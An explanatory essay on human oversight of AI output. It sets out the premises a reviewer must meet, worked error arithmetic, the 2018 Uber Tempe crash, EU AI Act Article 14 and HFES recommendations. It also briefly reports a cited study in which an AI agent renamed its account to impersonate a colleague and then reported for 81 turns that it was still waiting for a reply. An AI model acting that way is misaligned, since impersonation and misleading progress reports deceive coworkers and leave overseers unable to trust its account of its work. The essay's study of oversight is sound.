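If any premise is false, the error gets through. Suppose each of the five premises holds for 90% of the errors for which the earlier ones held. The reviewer then stops 0.9⁵, or 59%, of errors. If one premise holds only half the time, the figure drops to 33%. Raising that premise to 90% would restore the figure to 59%, but raising any one of the others to 100% would only bring it to 36%. An office should therefore find out which premise fails most often before it pays for a remedy.

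### Whether the evidence is there to see

A finished output may contain no sign of how it went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs by one team of AI agents. In 26 of those runs, a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who saw only the answer would not know this had happened.

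The best reply is that the evidence often exists elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs in detail, and in 72% of them the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In one published example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read the right entries in the 201-event log could have seen the problem.

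To find those entries, reviewers need to read more than the last few, because the typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. The figures are approximate because an AI model annotated the runs, and nobody tested whether people would notice the same evidence.

Other errors are invisible in any single case. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society points out in its policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* that even developers may not know what biases a system has learned. A hospital tool that ranks patients for follow-up calls could place those who speak little English slightly too low every time, and each ranking would look reasonable. Only someone who compares many cases could find the bias, so for this kind of error the first premise is false for an ordinary reviewer, however diligent.

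### Attention, knowledge and time

Even the 747 pilots missed a quarter of their callouts, so an employer can't assume that reviewers pay attention just because the job requires it. A signature doesn't prove attention either, since people can sign a document without reading it. But attention depends heavily on the job, which gives the second premise some support. People in the flight simulation experiments detected the automation's failures very efficiently when they had no other tasks. The premise is plausible for someone with a few drafts and an uninterrupted hour, but not for someone who approves drafts between meetings.

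The main difficulty for the third premise is Bainbridge's "impossible task" of judging a system that the company bought because it outperforms its staff. But judging work can be much easier than doing it. A reviewer may also need only enough knowledge to doubt an output, if someone else can resolve the doubt. A clerk who notices that an AI-drafted invoice doesn't match the order can refer it to a colleague without knowing which document is right. This reply works best for visible inconsistencies, because a missing symptom or an unasked question gives the reviewer nothing to doubt.

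### Authority to reject

A reviewer can have full formal authority to reject AI output but little in practice. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a ten-minute form, someone with 60 drafts to finish will probably reject only the worst. Reviewers also need the means to exercise their authority. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft into a dive. The pilots were in command, but they had little chance of overriding software they did not know about.

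This is probably the easiest of the five premises for an employer to make true. A manager can rule that a rejection stands until a second person overturns it, and can allow as much time for a rejected draft as it takes. The records will then show whether rejections stand. But giving reviewers more authority also lets a mistaken reviewer overturn correct outputs.

### Mistakes that people and models share

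A reviewer who is usually right may still be wrong about the same cases as the AI. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer working alone gets 200 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer is wrong on 20 of the AI's 100 errors and could correct the other 80. But if 60 of the reviewer's 200 mistakes fall on those 100 cases, the reviewer could correct only 40. The reviewer is 80% accurate either way, so measuring the reviewer's overall accuracy would not reveal the difference.

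Showing people the AI's answer first can increase the overlap, because people who anchor on a recommendation tend to look for information that confirms it, as HFES notes.

Still, the overlap is far from complete. In Shi and colleagues' data, unaided groups were often right where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong, so the harder problem is knowing when to believe the groups.

### Two criteria for success

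A reviewer who catches some errors may still not improve the overall result. One standard for judging this is that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, which shows whether the reviewer is worth having. The other is that they should do no worse than the person alone, which shows whether introducing the AI has done harm. A review process can meet either standard and fail the other, as in these two invented offices, which each handle 1,000 cases.

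| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, cases right | 920 | 700 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer corrects | 30 of 80 | 170 of 300 |
| Right outputs the reviewer spoils | 70 of 920 | 20 of 700 |
| Person and AI together, cases right | 880 | 850 |
| Person alone, cases right | 800 | 900 |
| Better than the AI alone? | No | Yes |
| No worse than the person alone? | Yes | No |

Office A would get more cases right without the reviewer, and Office B would get more right without the AI. Office B might reasonably keep the AI if it saves enough time, but the office should not say that the AI improves accuracy.

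Both patterns have occurred in experiments. In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, physicians did slightly better with the model than without it but far worse than the model alone, as in Office A. Schlicker's heart-sound experiment came to resemble Office B once the AI was failing badly.

Let p be the AI's error rate, h the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects and f the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review improves on the AI alone when

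p × h > (1 − p) × f

Office A's reviewer corrects 37.5% of the AI's errors but also makes 7.6% of its correct outputs wrong. When the AI's error rate is 8%, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 3.3% of correct outputs, so this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer still corrected 37.5% of errors, the limit would be 0.38%. Reviewers therefore have to become much more careful about overturning the AI as it improves.

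Counting cases treats all mistakes as equally serious. If each of Office A's 30 corrections prevented a death and each of the 70 spoiled outputs led to an unnecessary blood test, the reviewer would clearly be worth keeping. When mistakes differ in seriousness, the comparison has to be between the harm the reviewer prevents and the harm the reviewer causes.

HFES recommends a stricter version of the second criterion for safety-critical work. An AI system should be at least as safe as manual operation both when it is reliable and when it is not. Office A could fail this test. If the person working alone would have been right in 50 of the 80 cases the AI gets wrong, the AI makes the office worse on those cases, even though it gets more cases right overall. The stricter test protects against rare disasters that an average would hide. But it could exclude a system that prevents a hundred injuries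 and causes one, so regulators would have to decide whether to apply it that literally.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had installed its own driving system in a Volvo and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

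The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking when that would only reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator instead. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

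Four of the five premises appear to have held, and only the operator's attention failed. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the car slowly could see a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, which the car would have taken almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The operator had completed Uber's training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She could take control at any time, and nothing suggests that she would have misjudged a pedestrian she was looking at. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

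The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the video, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

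Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's automatic braking switched off whenever the test system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might have been worse, but the braking would not have depended on the operator's attention.

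### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A moral crumple zone is the person nearest to an automated system's failure, who takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish argues that the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447 both ended up in this position, partly because news coverage focused on human error.

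In Tempe, the operator faced the legal consequences. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's concept. The operator had effective control of the car and broke a clear rule against using a phone, so she was partly to blame. The case resembles a crumple zone because the consequences fell only on her, although Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring job, removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction and rarely looked at the video. Firing or prosecuting an operator leaves these conditions in place for the next one. Uber's changes after the crash were more useful. It brought back the second operator, monitored operators' attentiveness as they drove and made Volvo's emergency braking available.

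A reviewer who signs AI drafts can be in the same position with much less control. One way to judge whether blame is fair is to give the same draft to several competent colleagues under the same time pressure. If most of them miss the error, as most physicians in Biro's message experiment did, punishing the reviewer who signed the draft will not prevent the next error.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society recommends that developers assume liability for how their systems perform, because users often don't fully understand them. This would give developers a reason to fix faults. But the employer usually decides how many drafts each person reviews, and would have less reason to keep that number manageable if the developer paid for every failure. It would be better to divide liability according to who controlled the cause.

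### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including certain ones used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

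These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists the same dates for the oversight rules.

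Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see two weaknesses in its approach. First, the provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias also depends on motivation and working conditions, which the provider doesn't control. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but the automation-bias clause is not addressed to that organisation. Second, it would be difficult to prove in court that someone had relied on the AI too much, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

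Awareness is a weak remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced their commission errors only partly and their omission errors not at all. A provider could supply a good warning and a training video, and overseers could know about the bias and still make these errors. A regulator who took the word "effectively" seriously would need evidence of which errors overseers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites this requirement as one that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. Seeded errors would help, because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

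Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, requiring at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, caught no more errors than individuals did. However, the law can waive the requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, and mistaken identity can do serious harm in all of these.

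### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, which allows governments to adopt flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

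Green proposes to shift the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan.

Green's proposal doesn't depend on the claim that "people cannot do it," which may be too general. Physicians, for example, did remove about half of the remaining significant errors from their dictated notes. If review works in a particular office, the agency should be able to demonstrate it, and if it cannot, the public has no reason to count review as protection. Requiring public approval for every minor tool would be slow, so it makes most sense for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life.

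### Choosing, testing and supporting reviewers

Organisations test AI models before using them, but people also vary widely in ability. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on research by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test. Dobolyi concluded that an average person may be no better than a given facial-recognition system, and that employers need to measure how good each reviewer is.

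The study also found that the algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest. This suggests that the algorithms are good, but the best face recognisers might also share more of the algorithms' mistakes. Agreement figures alone cannot show whether they do. An employer should therefore select reviewers on how many of the system's errors they catch and how many of its correct matches they reject, as well as on general ability.

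Catch rates are more useful if someone finds out why each miss happened. After a reviewer approves a draft containing a seeded error, a manager can point to the passage and ask what is wrong with it. If the reviewer sees the mistake at once, attention probably failed. If they can't find it even with unlimited time, they lack knowledge or access to the evidence. If they noticed it the first time but approved the draft anyway, the problem is authority or pressure. These causes need different remedies, and more training would help with only some of them.

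Limiting volume makes the third premise more realistic. If a proper check takes six minutes, a reviewer with six hours can check 60 drafts. With 150 drafts, the reviewer has only 2.4 minutes for each. It is better to have them check the 60 riskiest and record the other 90 as unreviewed, so that nobody later relies on a check that didn't happen. But the organisation must then either hire more reviewers or admit that most drafts go out unchecked. Limits also don't guarantee attention. Uber capped driving time and required breaks, but the car in Tempe had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes when it crashed.

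Central monitoring can find patterns that no individual reviewer would notice, such as the biased patient rankings, but only if someone looks at the data. Uber's records show that it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it usually checked video only after someone reported a possible infraction. Checking a small random sample of video every week would have shown more accurately how common the problem was. Central monitoring usually finds errors after the fact, so it can't replace review where a single error would be disastrous.

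### Removing the human step

If the reviewer still introduces more errors than they correct after training and a lighter workload, the organisation should consider removing the step. This would save the reviewer's time and stop presenting an ineffective check as a safeguard. But the AI then has to be good enough to work without review. HFES recommends that autonomous systems in safety-critical work pass a certification process showing that they are at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people, including in hazardous conditions. An office with less at stake could limit the AI to reversible actions and check a sample of its output afterwards.

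An organisation may also have reasons to keep a human reviewer other than catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person, and the organisation may want one person to answer for the decision. These are good reasons, but the organisation shouldn't count the reviewer as protection against the AI's mistakes unless a test shows that the reviewer catches them.

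### The Society's recommendations

HFES makes 11 recommendations, which it repeated to the US government in 2025 in its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America’s AI Leadership*. Four apply to all AI systems. Developers should label AI output and identify its sources, mark fabricated content as fake, expose and remove biases, and accept liability. The other seven are for safety-critical uses and call for explanations, information about the system's current reliability, tests with real users, timely alerts, a safe state to fall back on, training after every update, and certification of autonomous systems.

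The recommendation to test with users is the most valuable because it covers every premise. Developers would have to show that representative users can detect the AI's failures and take over in the time available, even when they are distracted or not very alert. Under this recommendation, Uber would have had to test whether a lone operator on a familiar route would keep watching the road.

The advice on explanations and confidence needs more caution. HFES cites studies in which they helped, but in the experiments with language models, both could make people agree more often with wrong answers. Training after every update is sensible for a control room but hard to arrange when a supplier changes a model every few weeks. A short list of changes, followed by a test on known errors, would be more realistic in an office.

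The fallback recommendation relies least on human attention. When the AI fails, it should revert to a safe state, and it should never require people to perform beyond human limits. An AI agent follows this advice if it stops and preserves its work when it gets conflicting information, rather than carrying on until somebody objects.

### When the remedies make things worse

Hollnagel and Dekker doubt that this kind of engineering can solve the problem. They take the idea of an irony from Bainbridge, define it as a solution that enlarges the problem, and apply it to the field's main remedies: training, procedures, design and automation. In their view, all four treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, even though that variation keeps imperfect systems running.

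Their argument depends on the difference between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. A procedure covers the situations its author thought of. In other situations, following it can be more dangerous than breaking it, and an employer who insists on compliance discourages people from adapting. New equipment can also add work that its designers did not foresee. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a study of operating rooms in which a new monitoring system did not suit the way anaesthetic teams worked. Before each operation, the staff had to assign labels, reset sensors and rearrange the screen just to follow the patient's blood pressure.

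Review procedures can go wrong in the same way. A manager who finds missed errors adds a 30-item checklist, which takes time away from reading. Reviewers start ticking all the boxes at the end, so the records show complete compliance while more errors get through, and the manager adds ten more items.

Hollnagel and Dekker give examples and arguments, not measurements, so they don't show that the remedies usually do harm. Some remedies clearly help, such as Chapanis's reshaped controls and training that includes failures. Variation isn't always useful either, since watching television while supervising a car also departs from the procedure. Their criticism best supports trying a remedy in the real workplace before making it compulsory.

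They also suggest asking staff to name "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make the system work. A reviewer might answer that approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it takes ten minutes.
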